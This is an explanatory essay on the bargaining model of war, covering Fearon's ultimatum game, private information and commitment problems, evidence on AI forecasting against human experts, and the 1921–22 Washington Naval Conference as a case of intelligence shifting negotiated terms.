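# The bargaining model of war when one side has superior intelligence and forecasting

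## Why states fight when a bargain would leave both better off

The bargaining model of war treats armed conflict as a failed negotiation. Two states want the same thing, such as a province or control of a strait. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it, but if they fight, both lose lives and money whatever the result. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this view has replaced an older one in widely used textbooks of international relations. The older view held that a war needed only a motive, which was that the victor won something worth more to it than it lost by fighting. The bargaining model also includes the loser's side. The victor gains only what the loser gives up, so fighting adds nothing to what the two states have between them and destroys a good deal of it. If they had agreed beforehand on the division that the war was going to produce, both would have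 avoided the losses of fighting.

States sometimes fight even though a bargain would leave both better off, which *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) calls the inefficiency puzzle of war. The standard treatment, *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), found that several of the reasons scholars usually give for war don't explain this. The lack of a world government leaves states free to attack, but it doesn't stop them from settling. A state may also expect to gain more from a war than it will lose. That makes war better than doing nothing, but not necessarily better than the best deal the other side would accept.

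In Fearon's example, two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight for it, at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the full amount. Fighting is then worth an average of $30 to each of them (half of $100, less the $20), so any split that gives each person more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

### The bargaining range

The same reasoning applies to states, with letters in place of dollar amounts. The two states are the leader, which has better intelligence and forecasting, and the rival. That advantage is left out of this first version of the game, and the leader need not be the stronger state militarily. The leader demands a share x of a prize worth 1, leaving 1 − x for the rival, which either accepts or fights. Economists call this an ultimatum game because one side makes a single offer and the other cannot make a counteroffer.

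If they fight, the leader wins the whole prize with probability p and gets nothing otherwise. Whoever wins, the leader bears a cost cA and the rival bears a cost cB. On average, war is worth p − cA to the leader and 1 − p − cB to the rival. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of what is in dispute, so a state that cares intensely about a province has a low cost even if it expects heavy casualties. In the model, a low cost represents high resolve, where resolve is a state's willingness to bear the costs of war relative to what it wants from the dispute.

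Each side has a reservation point, the worst settlement it would accept rather than fight. The leader will not take less than x = p − cA. The rival accepts as long as its share is at least as good as war, which means

1 − x ≥ 1 − p − cB, or x ≤ p + cB.

Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between p − cA and p + cB to fighting, and these settlements make up the bargaining range. The range has width cA + cB, which is the surplus the two sides save together by staying at peace. This surplus does not depend on p, so a lopsided balance of power shifts the range without changing its width.

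Suppose p = 0.6, cA = 0.10 and cB = 0.15. War is worth 0.50 to the leader and 0.25 to the rival, a total of 0.75, so fighting destroys a quarter of the prize. The bargaining range for the leader's share runs from 0.50 to 0.75. A settlement at 0.60 would give the leader 0.60 instead of 0.50 and the rival 0.40 instead of 0.25.

In the ultimatum game, a leader that knows all these numbers demands 0.75 rather than 0.60, because 0.75 is the most the rival will accept. The rival agrees because fighting would bring it no more than the 0.25 it keeps, and by convention an indifferent state accepts. The leader gets the entire surplus only because it makes the offer. If the rival made the offer, the settlement would be 0.50. With full information, there is no war in either case, and who makes the offer affects only how the two states divide the surplus.

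Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that one side would win, even if the two states estimate it differently. Second, neither state prefers an even chance of all or nothing to a certain half. (If the states are risk-averse, the bargaining range is wider.) Third, the prize is divisible. None of these assumptions is very demanding, so the result challenges the view that states often have no bargain acceptable to both.

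### A rival whose costs are hidden

Now suppose the rival's cost of war is either 0.05 or 0.25, and only the rival knows which. Everything else stays as before. The rival now has private information, which is something one side knows about itself that the other does not.

A rival with the low cost accepts any demand up to 0.65, and one with the high cost accepts any demand up to 0.85. Only those two demands are worth considering. A demand of 0.75, for example, would lead the low-cost rival to fight, as 0.85 would, but would gain less from the high-cost rival.

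| Leader's demand | If the rival's cost is 0.05 | If the rival's cost is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 (safe) | Peace: leader 0.65, rival 0.35 | Peace: leader 0.65, rival 0.35 |
| 0.85 (risky) | War: leader 0.50, rival 0.35 | Peace: leader 0.85, rival 0.15 |

Let q be the chance that the rival has the high cost. The safe demand brings the leader 0.65 for certain. The risky one brings 0.85 with probability q and a war worth 0.50 otherwise, so it is better when

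0.85q + 0.50(1 − q) > 0.65,

which simplifies to 0.35q > 0.15, or q > 3/7. Once the leader thinks the chance of a high-cost rival is above roughly 43%, it gambles. Powell calls this choice the risk-return trade-off: a bigger demand pays more if it succeeds and is more likely to fail.

The risky demand is rational for the leader but lowers the two sides' combined expected payoff. At q = 1/2, it gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.675, only 0.025 more than the safe demand, and carries an even chance of war. A high-cost rival gets 0.20 less than it would under the safe demand. A low-cost rival gets 0.35 either way, but it fights if the leader makes the risky demand, and the war destroys 0.15 of the prize.

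The threshold of 3/7 is the leader's cost plus the rival's low cost, divided by the leader's cost plus the rival's high cost (0.15/0.35). It does not depend on the balance of power p, but it falls as the leader's own cost of war falls, so a leader with lower costs gambles at a smaller chance of facing a high-cost rival. If cA fell from 0.10 to 0.02, a 26% chance would be enough.

Fearon proves a more general version, in which the rival's cost can take any value from zero up. The leader raises its demand until the gain from asking for slightly more balances the added risk of refusal. If its own costs are small enough, its best demand always carries some risk of war. If the rival's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.30, which keeps the average at 0.15, and p and cA are unchanged, the leader's best demand is 0.70. Rivals with costs below 0.10 refuse it, so the chance of war is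 one in three.

Surprisingly, a leader is less likely to go to war when it expects a resolute opponent. Just below q = 3/7, the leader plays safe and there is no war. Just above it, the chance of war jumps to 4/7, because the leader now fights every low-cost rival. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* reaches the same conclusion about threats in general: coercers who believe their target is resolute ask for less, so they more often get what they ask for without a fight.

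Sechser's main case is the Soviet pressure on Finland in the autumn of 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base at Hankö, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border near Leningrad. He also wanted to avoid a war that would distract the Red Army from Germany. Soviet negotiators spent months trying to find Finland's reservation point. At one stage they pointed at a map and repeatedly asked, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns understood the purpose of the question and refused to cooperate. Stalin, confident that Finland would not dare to resist, passed up several chances to accept a Finnish counteroffer. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded.

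The gamble mostly remains when the take-it-or-leave-it rule is dropped and states can make counteroffers, as they do in real diplomacy. Fey and Kenkel (2019) observe in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* that two types of rival who both settle must get the same terms, because otherwise the one with the worse deal would copy the other's behaviour at the table. So however long the talks last, the less resolute types accept one common settlement and the more resolute ones fight, just as they would after an ultimatum. The proof covers a large class of bargaining procedures but excludes those in which the talks themselves change what a war would bring (through a surprise attack, for instance). Fey and Kenkel also show that a state that cannot see its opponent's type can do no better than make a well-chosen ultimatum.

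*Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (Leventoglu and Tarar, 2008), however, attributes the stark choice between acceptance and war to models that give one side all the bargaining leverage. In the paper's alternative model, the two sides can also reach agreement after a delay.

### Why the rival cannot simply say which it is

The leader cannot learn the rival's costs of war by asking, because both types would claim that their costs are low. A low-cost rival would say so because this might bring the demand down to 0.65 and avert a war. A high-cost rival would make the same claim because it keeps 0.35 if the leader believes it, but only 0.15 if it tells the truth. Fearon proves that, at least if the leader does not choose its demand at random, an announcement that does not directly affect payoffs changes neither the leader's demand nor the risk of war.

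Ignorance alone does not explain war, because states could clear it up by talking if they had no incentive to mislead each other. In July 1914 Russian officials told the German government more than once that Russia would not stand by while Austria crushed Serbia. The warnings were true but made little impression. Days before one of the plainest of them, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany stood behind Austria to avoid looking like the aggressor, and for the same reason did not ask the British directly what they would do. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a sharper warning until 29 July, by which time diplomatic and military moves had made it harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

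States also hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service and knew Russia's weaknesses in the Far East in detail. Japanese ministers wanted a compromise and would have gained from correcting the Russian estimate, but they had no way to do so. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and proving it would have meant revealing the plan of attack, which would have ruined the plan. Japan went to war despite understanding its opponent well, partly because it could not credibly reveal its own strength.

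A state can make its threats more credible by doing things an irresolute state would hesitate to do, such as mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking its government's reputation at home on standing firm. In the ultimatum game, however, signals that only burn money are of little use. A high-cost rival would gain 0.20 by passing as a low-cost one, so a signal would have to cost more than 0.20 to deter it from bluffing. The low-cost rival has no reason to send that signal, because it ends up with 0.35 whether or not the leader believes it. Signals that make backing down painful can win a state better terms, but they can also lock it into a fight. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, find that such signals can make war more likely than burning money would. They propose that a defending state commit, before it knows its own resolve, to a rule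 setting how much it will spend on signals at each level of resolve, and they discuss laws and automated algorithms as ways to enforce the rule.

Talk alone can sometimes be informative. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, studies bargaining in which both sides keep part of the surplus. In that setting, a large demand raises the other side's estimate of a state's resolve, even though making the demand requires no sacrifice. The complete failure of talk is a feature of the ultimatum game, where the side making the offer takes everything it safely can.

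### Explanations that do not rest on hidden information

Two states that know everything about each other may still fight if they cannot trust each other to keep a deal. This commitment problem arises when one side would later have reason to break the agreement, for example because its power is growing, and no court can enforce the deal. Fearon thinks this problem also contributed to the war between Finland and the Soviet Union in 1939, since the Finns feared that Stalin would use the islands to extract more concessions.

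States may also fight because the prize cannot be split. If only one prince can sit on a throne, there may be no settlement inside the bargaining range. Fearon doubts that this explains much, because states can compensate each other or link one dispute to another, and Powell argues that the underlying problem is one of commitment. Even when one side must get the whole prize, both would prefer an agreement such as drawing lots to fighting, if they could rely on the loser to accept the result.

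States may also fight because their rulers' incentives differ from their countries'. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli compare a ruler's risks and potential gains from war with the country's. If these match and the states can enforce their agreements, some payment from one country to the other will always prevent war, but if they differ enough, no payment will. A ruler who bears none of the costs of war narrows the range of possible bargains but does not eliminate it. Some bargain remains possible unless someone in power also expects a larger share of the gains from war than of the gains from a settlement.

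These explanations show how war is possible, but they are much less useful for predicting when it will come. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for war, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The comparison is exact in the example with q = 1/2, where an observer who knew everything the leader knew would still give even odds of war.

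A leader that could see its rival's costs could fit its demand to the rival it actually faced, and would no longer have a reason to gamble on a demand the rival might reject. But better intelligence, perhaps with the help of AI, may not bring peace. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that bargaining breaks down because the parties have reasons to hide what they know, and that more capable AI does not remove those reasons by default. The rival would still not know the leader's strength and resolve, or how much the leader had found out. When only one side's private information disappears, settlements may shift in favor of the better-informed state, war may become more likely, or both may happen under different conditions.

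## What an AI-enabled information edge would consist of

In the ultimatum game, the only thing the leader doesn't know is the rival's cost of war. To estimate it, a real government has to collect facts, infer what it cannot observe, and forecast what the rival will do and how a war would turn out. The information edge is the leader's combined advantage over the rival in these three activities. AI may help a great deal with one of them and very little with another.

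### Facts, inferences and forecasts

Governments collect facts with sensors, intercepted messages and intrusions into computer networks. A satellite image might show that a rival has left its reserves at home, but it can't directly show what leaders want to know, which is how willing the rival is to fight.

The state with the intelligence lead has to infer its rival's cost of war from what it can see. Suppose that cost is either low or high, and the leading state considers the two equally likely. In a crisis, a high-cost rival leaves its reserves at home 80% of the time, and a low-cost one 40% of the time. Once the leading state sees the reserves at home, the chance that the rival has a high cost rises from 1/2 to 2/3 (0.8 divided by 0.8 + 0.4). If it then concludes that the cost is high, it will be wrong one time in three, even though it is certain about the reserves. A sharper image would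 not change that, but a second clue, such as the rival's fuel purchases, might.

Forecasting covers both the rival's decisions and the result of a war, which the model represents as p, the probability that one side wins. Forecasting the rival's decision takes no extra skill in the model, because a rival with a known cost of fighting accepts any demand up to a known limit, but real governments are less predictable.

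Some of what the leader wants to know is secret, and some is still undecided. The rival's missile count is secret, because someone knows it and a good enough spy could find it out. But if the rival's cabinet has never discussed a demand, the ministers themselves may not know whether they would accept it. The leader can at best form a good estimate of the probability that they would, so some risk of refusal remains even if it has read every file the rival owns.

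### AI against the best human forecasters

The evidence is strongest for forecasts made from public information. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that compare AI bots with a team of ten proven human forecasters. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events in the following months, and the humans answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten best bots and scored them against the human team, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The bots scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

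The latest round was even closer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of −0.26 for the bots, far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported the first AI victory in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, where bots and people compete on one leaderboard.

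ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. Some of its questions come from data series such as interest rates, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which depend more on judgment.

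Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with a human baseline that hasn't changed since. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute also concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time. The Metaculus results don't have this problem, because the people and the bots answer the same questions in the same months.

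ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions, and this weakness matters more for a state in a dispute. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August had beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. A rival can look up the same price, so a forecast gives the leader an edge only if it is better than what the rival can get for free.

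The questions also differ greatly from those that arise in crisis bargaining. Geopolitics is one of 17 categories in the Metaculus tournament, and a typical question asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Unlike a government in a crisis, Tesla has little reason to deceive the forecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that few of the test questions resemble its clients' problems, which often involve new situations with little data. Someone also has to choose the questions, and in the company's trials AI models wrote questions that relied on data that did not exist.

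A leader choosing a demand needs a conditional forecast, such as whether the rival will fight if the demand is 0.85. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told Alexander that the systems probably still trail top superforecasters on conditional questions.

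Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a leader deciding how much to demand. States tend to demand more from rivals that look weak, so large demands may often have been accepted peacefully, even if raising the demand on any given rival makes war more likely. The leader needs to know how changing the demand would affect the risk of war. To test whether AI can forecast the effects of such choices, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows.

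### Machine forecasts of armed conflict

Researchers have used computer models to forecast armed conflict for years, mostly by projecting recent violence forward. The main public system, VIEWS, predicts monthly conflict deaths in each country. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024) describes a contest in which 13 teams attached probabilities to such predictions. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), the teams submitted forecasts for the next twelve months by the end of June 2024, so they could not fit their models to the outcomes they were predicting.

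*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a model that uses only the timing and location of past fighting. It outperforms an earlier version of VIEWS at predicting where violence will occur, although VIEWS also uses other data, such as protests and geography. But a simple forecast of no change remains competitive on the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each forecast probability and the outcome (1 if violence occurred, 0 if it did not).

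The Brier score, where lower is better, is a poor guide to how well someone forecasts crises, because crises are rare. If war breaks out in one case out of 100, a forecaster who always gives a 1% chance scores 0.0099, and one who always rules out war scores 0.0100. The two look almost equally good, although neither forecaster gave any warning of the war.

Forecasts also become less useful as they extend further into the future. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests its model over six-month periods and judges that twelve months is probably too far ahead to predict reliably.

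Language models can do worse than simple statistical models at forecasting whether a conflict will escalate. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, whether deaths in a given country would exceed 130% of their recent level over the next 30 days. On 660 test cases from 22 countries, both did worse than a regression using eleven measures of recent violence. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in any of the 120 cases from the countries with the heaviest press coverage relative to their violence, so it missed all five escalations that occurred, including Israel in October 2023. The regression predicted all five but also gave 17 false alarms. The language models are old, and in the main test they received only the country and the dates, but adding recent event counts lowered their overall scores.

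In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested newer models on 11 moments in the early stages of the 2026 war with Iran. They gave the models only the news published before each moment and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals. The day before American and Israeli strikes began, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave considerable weight to reports of progress in talks in Geneva. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave diplomacy much less weight, on the grounds that the military build-up had gained its own momentum. Public news could not show whether Washington had secretly decided to attack or was still undecided.

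### Intelligence agencies and simulated leaders

It is harder to judge what agencies can do with secret data. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes AI as already part of intelligence collection and analysis. It cites reports that contractors working with American special forces tested a tool for predicting Taliban attacks. In late 2024, Anthropic and Meta agreed to make their models available to American defence and national security agencies. These examples are evidence that agencies are adopting AI, but they don't show how accurate the systems are or whether officials trust them too much.

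In a 2026 commentary in The Cipher Brief, analysts describe reviewing hundreds of simulated paths for the confrontation between the United States and Iran. The simulations included cognitive profiles of key leaders and rarely produced formal settlements, so it was a surprise when the two countries then announced a ceasefire.

One explanation in the commentary is that negotiators had more room for a deal than outsiders could see, which would make the missing information a secret. Another is that the leaders' priorities changed under pressure, in which case even complete access to their files beforehand might not have revealed the outcome. The ceasefire may also be a way of managing the conflict without settling it, and the simulations produced many arrangements of that kind. In any case, a single surprise cannot show that a low probability estimate was wrong.

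### Whether better prediction would make war less likely

According to one argument, AI prediction will reduce private information and so remove one cause of war, mainly when a great power faces a small one. The great power benefits from the new tools, while the small one is less able to make itself unpredictable. Consistent with this, countries with reconnaissance satellites have been less likely to get into high-casualty disputes.

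The same argument implies little change between two great powers. Each wants to avoid a costly war but also wants better terms, so each has a reason to create new uncertainty as the other's AI removes the old. Military strength and the costs of war are hard to predict and easy to misrepresent. A state can, for example, arm unpredictably or keep a weapons programme out of its published budget.

The case of the great power and the small one is less reassuring than it looks, because a great power that can predict where the small one's forces will be can also fight it at lower cost. Lower war costs make a leader more willing to risk a demand that could lead to war, as in the earlier example. This effect disappears only if the leader knows the rival's reservation point well enough not to have to gamble. Better prediction also does little to restrain a ruler who expects to gain from a war that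 harms the country, the problem Jackson and Morelli describe.

An AI-enabled information edge could also weaken strategic stability, the condition in which neither side feels pressure to strike first in a crisis. If AI could combine data from drones, satellites and undersea sensors to track a rival's mobile missile launchers and submarines, the rival might fire its nuclear missiles for fear of losing them.

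Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that AI would make it easy to find and destroy an opponent's missile forces. An attacker would have to track launchers across a large country simultaneously, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved, while the other side tried to hide them. At sea, small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. AI could also help stability if faster detection of a missile launch gave leaders more time to recognise a false alarm.

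Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest early on, when armed forces may trust AI more than its performance justifies. States that doubt their ability to retaliate also have the strongest reason to take risks with it, and he suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation tempting. An information edge could therefore backfire, because the better the leader becomes at finding the rival's weapons, the more reason the rival has to automate part of its launch decisions to speed them up.

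This reassurance depends partly on the pace of technology. Horowitz accepts that the risk would grow if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts assume. To show how uncertain the pace is, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected machines to need about 45 years to do mathematical research by themselves. Yet de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, already describes AI as able to solve important open problems in mathematics. This weakens any argument that relies on slow progress in AI itself, although it doesn't mean that batteries for underwater drones have improved.

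### How long a one-sided edge could last

Forecasting skill spreads quickly. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, and several companies sell the specialised ones. When Metaculus compared 65 bots that all used the same prompt, one built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek came fifth, and its confidence interval overlapped the winner's. In the main tournament, the best bot with publicly available code, which a rival government could download, finished 11th out of 173.

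Rivals can also get some of the same information, since commercial satellite companies sell images that once only a few governments could obtain. But during a crisis a supplier may refuse to sell, or the leading state may forbid the sale, so a rival that depends on foreign images or models could lose access to them.

The leader's wiretaps, agents, access to foreign networks and skill in using new tools are much harder to copy than its AI models. Horowitz argues that leading in a technology is less than half of what it takes to turn it into military power, and that the winners are usually those who work out the strategy and doctrine for using it. A rival with an equally good model may therefore remain behind for years. If both states run the same model but only the leader has stolen the other's files, the spread of AI does not close the gap and may even widen it, because a better model can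 extract more information from each file.

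## Settlements when the leader knows what its rival will accept

Suppose the leader in the two-type example, where the rival's cost of war is either 0.05 or 0.25, learns that cost for certain from a source before making its demand. It then demands 0.65 from a low-cost rival and 0.85 from a high-cost one. Each demand leaves the rival exactly what it would expect from war, so the rival accepts.

The source's effect depends on what the leader would have done without it. If the chance of a high-cost rival is 0.5, an uninformed leader risks demanding 0.85 and goes to war half the time. An informed leader settles with the low-cost rival for 0.65 instead of fighting it for an average of 0.50, so its expected payoff rises from 0.675 to 0.75. The rival loses nothing, because a high-cost rival would have faced the demand of 0.85 anyway and a low-cost one gets 0.35 whether it settles or fights.

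If the chance of a high-cost rival is only 0.3, an uninformed leader demands 0.65, which either type of rival accepts, so there is no war even without the source. With the source, the leader can raise its demand to 0.85 when the rival's cost is high. Its expected payoff rises from 0.65 to 0.71, and the whole gain comes from the high-cost rival, whose share falls from 0.35 to 0.15.

| Effect of the source | High-cost rival 50% likely | High-cost rival 30% likely |
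|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | Falls from 50% to zero | Zero either way |
| Leader's expected payoff | Rises from 0.675 to 0.75 | Rises from 0.65 to 0.71 |
| High-cost rival's share | 0.15 either way | Falls from 0.35 to 0.15 |
| Low-cost rival's payoff | 0.35 either way | 0.35 either way |

The same intelligence therefore prevents a war when the leader would otherwise have gambled, but only changes how the prize is divided when the leader would have played safe. The informed leader's demands are 0.65 and 0.85 in both cases, so an observer can't tell from them whether intelligence kept the peace. The observer would also need to know what the leader would have demanded without it.

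How much the leader values the source is a poor guide to whether it prevents wars. If q is again the chance of a high-cost rival, the source is worth 0.20q to a leader that would otherwise have played safe and 0.15(1 − q) to one that would otherwise have gambled. Both formulas give about 0.086 at the threshold of q = 3/7, where the source is worth most. Leaders just below and just above the threshold therefore value it almost equally, but the source prevents wars only above the threshold.

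With more than two types of rival, both effects usually occur together. In the earlier example, where the rival's war costs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.30, the uninformed leader demands 0.70 and receives 0.633 on average. With perfect knowledge, it never fights and receives 0.75 on average, a gain of 0.117. About 0.05 of this gain comes from settling with rivals it would have fought. The other 0.067 comes from rivals that would have settled anyway but now concede 0.10 more on average.

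This assumes that the leader's intelligence is never wrong. A leader with good but imperfect intelligence may still demand more than its rival will accept.

### The leader as a seller of peace

Economists call the same pattern price discrimination when shops do it. In this analogy, the leader is selling peace. War is worth 0.50 to it, so anything it gets above 0.50 is the price the rival pays to avoid fighting. A low-cost rival will pay up to 0.15, and a high-cost rival up to 0.35.

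A shop that cannot tell its customers apart has to choose between a low price that everyone will pay and a high price that drives some of them away. If it knew the most each customer would pay, it could charge exactly that and lose no sales. Customers who would otherwise have gone without the product would be no worse off, since they would pay exactly what it is worth to them. Customers willing to pay a lot would lose the bargain they got when the shop had to keep its price low for others.

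Competition limits what a well-informed seller can charge, though, because an overcharged customer can often go to another shop. A state facing a demand for its territory has no such alternative, because only the state making the demand can offer it peace.

### When the rival makes the offer

The leader gains from its knowledge because it makes the only offer. If the rival makes the only offer instead and knows the leader's cost of war, the settlement is 0.50, whether the rival's own cost is low or high. The leader may know that a high-cost rival would have accepted as little as 0.15, but it has no chance to use that knowledge. The knowledge doesn't benefit the leader in this case, because the two sides would have avoided war and reached the same settlement without it.

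If a coin toss decided who made the offer, the source would be worth half as much as when the leader always makes it. With even odds of a high-cost rival, the leader would gain 0.0375 on average instead of 0.075.

If the rival makes the offer without knowing the leader's costs, war can occur even when the leader has complete information about the rival. Suppose the leader's cost of war is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, so that the smallest share it will accept is 0.58 or 0.42, respectively. A low-cost rival can offer 0.58 and keep 0.42 for certain. If it offers 0.42 instead, it keeps 0.58 half the time and otherwise fights a war worth 0.35 to it, for an average of 0.465. The rival therefore offers 0.42, and war occurs half the time.

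The rival could also resist when the leader makes the offer if it could commit in advance to refusing a lopsided deal. If it can't, the right to make a final offer lets the leader use its knowledge to get better terms.

### When the leader learns bit by bit and cannot hold to its price

Governments rarely learn everything at once or make a single final offer. Daley and Green (2018), in *Bargaining and News*, study a buyer that makes repeated offers while it learns about what it is buying. In their example, a large firm wants to acquire a startup, and only the startup knows whether its invention is good or poor. News about the invention arrives gradually but is never conclusive, and both sides lose from delay. A startup with a good invention will not sell below a certain high price, while one with a poor invention would accept very little.

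The buyer lowers its offer after bad news but gains nothing by doing so. Daley and Green prove that it does exactly as well as it would if the price were fixed at the good owner's minimum and it could choose only when to buy.

This happens because the buyer cannot commit to keeping its offer low. When the seller refuses, the buyer becomes more confident that the invention is good and is tempted to raise the offer. The owner of a poor invention expects this and holds out. The buyer therefore offers more than a poor invention is worth to it. It loses money whenever the seller accepts, and it makes such offers only because it learns something from a refusal. A buyer that could commit in advance to its whole series of offers would do better, since it could buy a poor invention at once for less than it was worth.

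More accurate news still helps the buyer judge when to pay the full price. This benefit disappears if the buyer would be willing to pay the price the owner of a good invention would accept, even for a poor one. The buyer then offers that price immediately, without waiting for the news, and the seller accepts.

The crisis example resembles this last case, since the leader prefers a settlement at 0.65 to war with either type of rival. If the leader lowered its demand after every refusal, a high-cost rival would refuse 0.85 and wait, so the leader would settle for 0.65 immediately and gain nothing from its growing knowledge. The comparison is loose, because a refusal in Daley and Green's model leads to delay rather than war. But it shows how much the earlier results depend on the ultimatum, which prevents the leader from lowering its demand.

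The outcome is different in an extension of the model where conclusive news, which fully reveals the seller's type, can arrive at any moment. The owner of a poor invention then has a reason to settle before the news arrives, so the buyer can get a lower price. If such news arrives once a year on average and both sides discount the future at 5% a year, a buyer who is already almost sure that the invention is poor keeps about 95% of its value.

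A decoded telegram containing the other side's instructions is close to conclusive news. In the model, however, the seller knows when the buyer has found out, whereas in the best-documented diplomatic cases the side whose telegrams were being read didn't know it.

### The Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22

The United States, Britain and Japan met in Washington in November 1921 to limit their battle fleets. Without an agreement, they faced an expensive race to build battleships rather than an immediate war, so the conference is better evidence about how intelligence shifts the terms of a deal than about whether it prevents fighting.

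Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference with a proposal he had kept secret. All three countries would stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and scrap many of those they had. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the American ships to be scrapped included 13 under construction and two battleships already launched. For every five American and five British capital ships, Japan would have three. Japan wanted 3.5, or 70% of American strength instead of 60%. Naval officers on both sides thought this difference might decide whether Japan could hold off the American fleet in a war.

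The Americans could read Japan's diplomatic telegrams. Herbert Yardley ran a codebreaking office in New York, later famous as the Black Chamber, for the State Department and the Army. According to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*, his staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages in a few months. Some of them gave the lowest ratio that Tokyo would accept. Hughes held out for 5-5-3, and Japan agreed.

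The usual account gives the codebreakers much of the credit. The NSA's *Yardley and Yap* repeats that account and also describes a smaller success from the same months, when the United States was disputing Japan's control of the undersea cables that met on the Pacific island of Yap. Decoded messages showed that Japan was eager to settle as long as the Americans respected its mandate over the island, and that Britain and France were withdrawing their support for Japan. Hughes pressed the American case hard. The United States accepted the mandate and got the rights it wanted over the cable to Guam.

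Ferris (2016), in *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932*, is more doubtful about the naval ratio. Britain and the United States both wanted 5-5-3 and had strong bargaining positions, so Japan might have accepted it anyway. The New York Times had also guessed how far Japan would go, and a secret source gives a leader little advantage when newspaper readers can reach the same conclusion.

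Hughes's telegrams support this doubt. In the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, sent shortly after the conference opened, he told his ambassador in Tokyo that the ratio was essential. He said he had based it on the existing fleets, including the work already done on unfinished ships, and that a strict count would have put Japan nearer to 50%. Hughes would hardly have mentioned codebreaking in such a telegram, but his case for the ratio does not depend on it. He also quoted a press statement in which the head of Japan's delegation, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, asked for a proportion "slightly greater than 60 percent", so any newspaper reader could see that Japan's demand for 70% was negotiable.

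Japan also got something in return. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a 1936 meeting of American officials at which one read aloud from the conference's unpublished minutes. According to the minutes, on 2 December 1921 Katō told Hughes and the British delegate, Arthur Balfour, that he believed Japan was entitled to 70%. He asked how he could justify 60% to his own people, and said it would help if the United States agreed not to add to its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii, though he would still find 60% very hard to accept. Hughes replied that he would consider a freeze only as part of a settlement that included the American ratio. The treaty contained both, and the official who had searched the minutes in 1936 judged that the freeze was largely a concession to Japan.

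Hughes probably gave up little by agreeing not to build major bases in Guam and the Philippines. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, he believed that Congress would never pay for them in peacetime. But the agreement left the United States poorly placed to send its fleet against Japan early in a war, and so made Japan dominant in the western Pacific. The ultimatum game has only one prize to divide, but in Washington, when Japan had to give way on the ratio, it could ask for a concession on another issue. The Americans could not infer what that concession would be from the lowest ratio Japan would accept.

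Ferris even argues that Japan did better from the treaty than Britain or the United States. Japan had the weakest of the three fleets and would have fallen further behind in a building race. It also scrapped far fewer ships than either of the others. Over the following years, Congress did not pay for all the ships the treaty allowed, and the real balance between the American, British and Japanese navies shifted from 5-5-3 towards 4-5-3.

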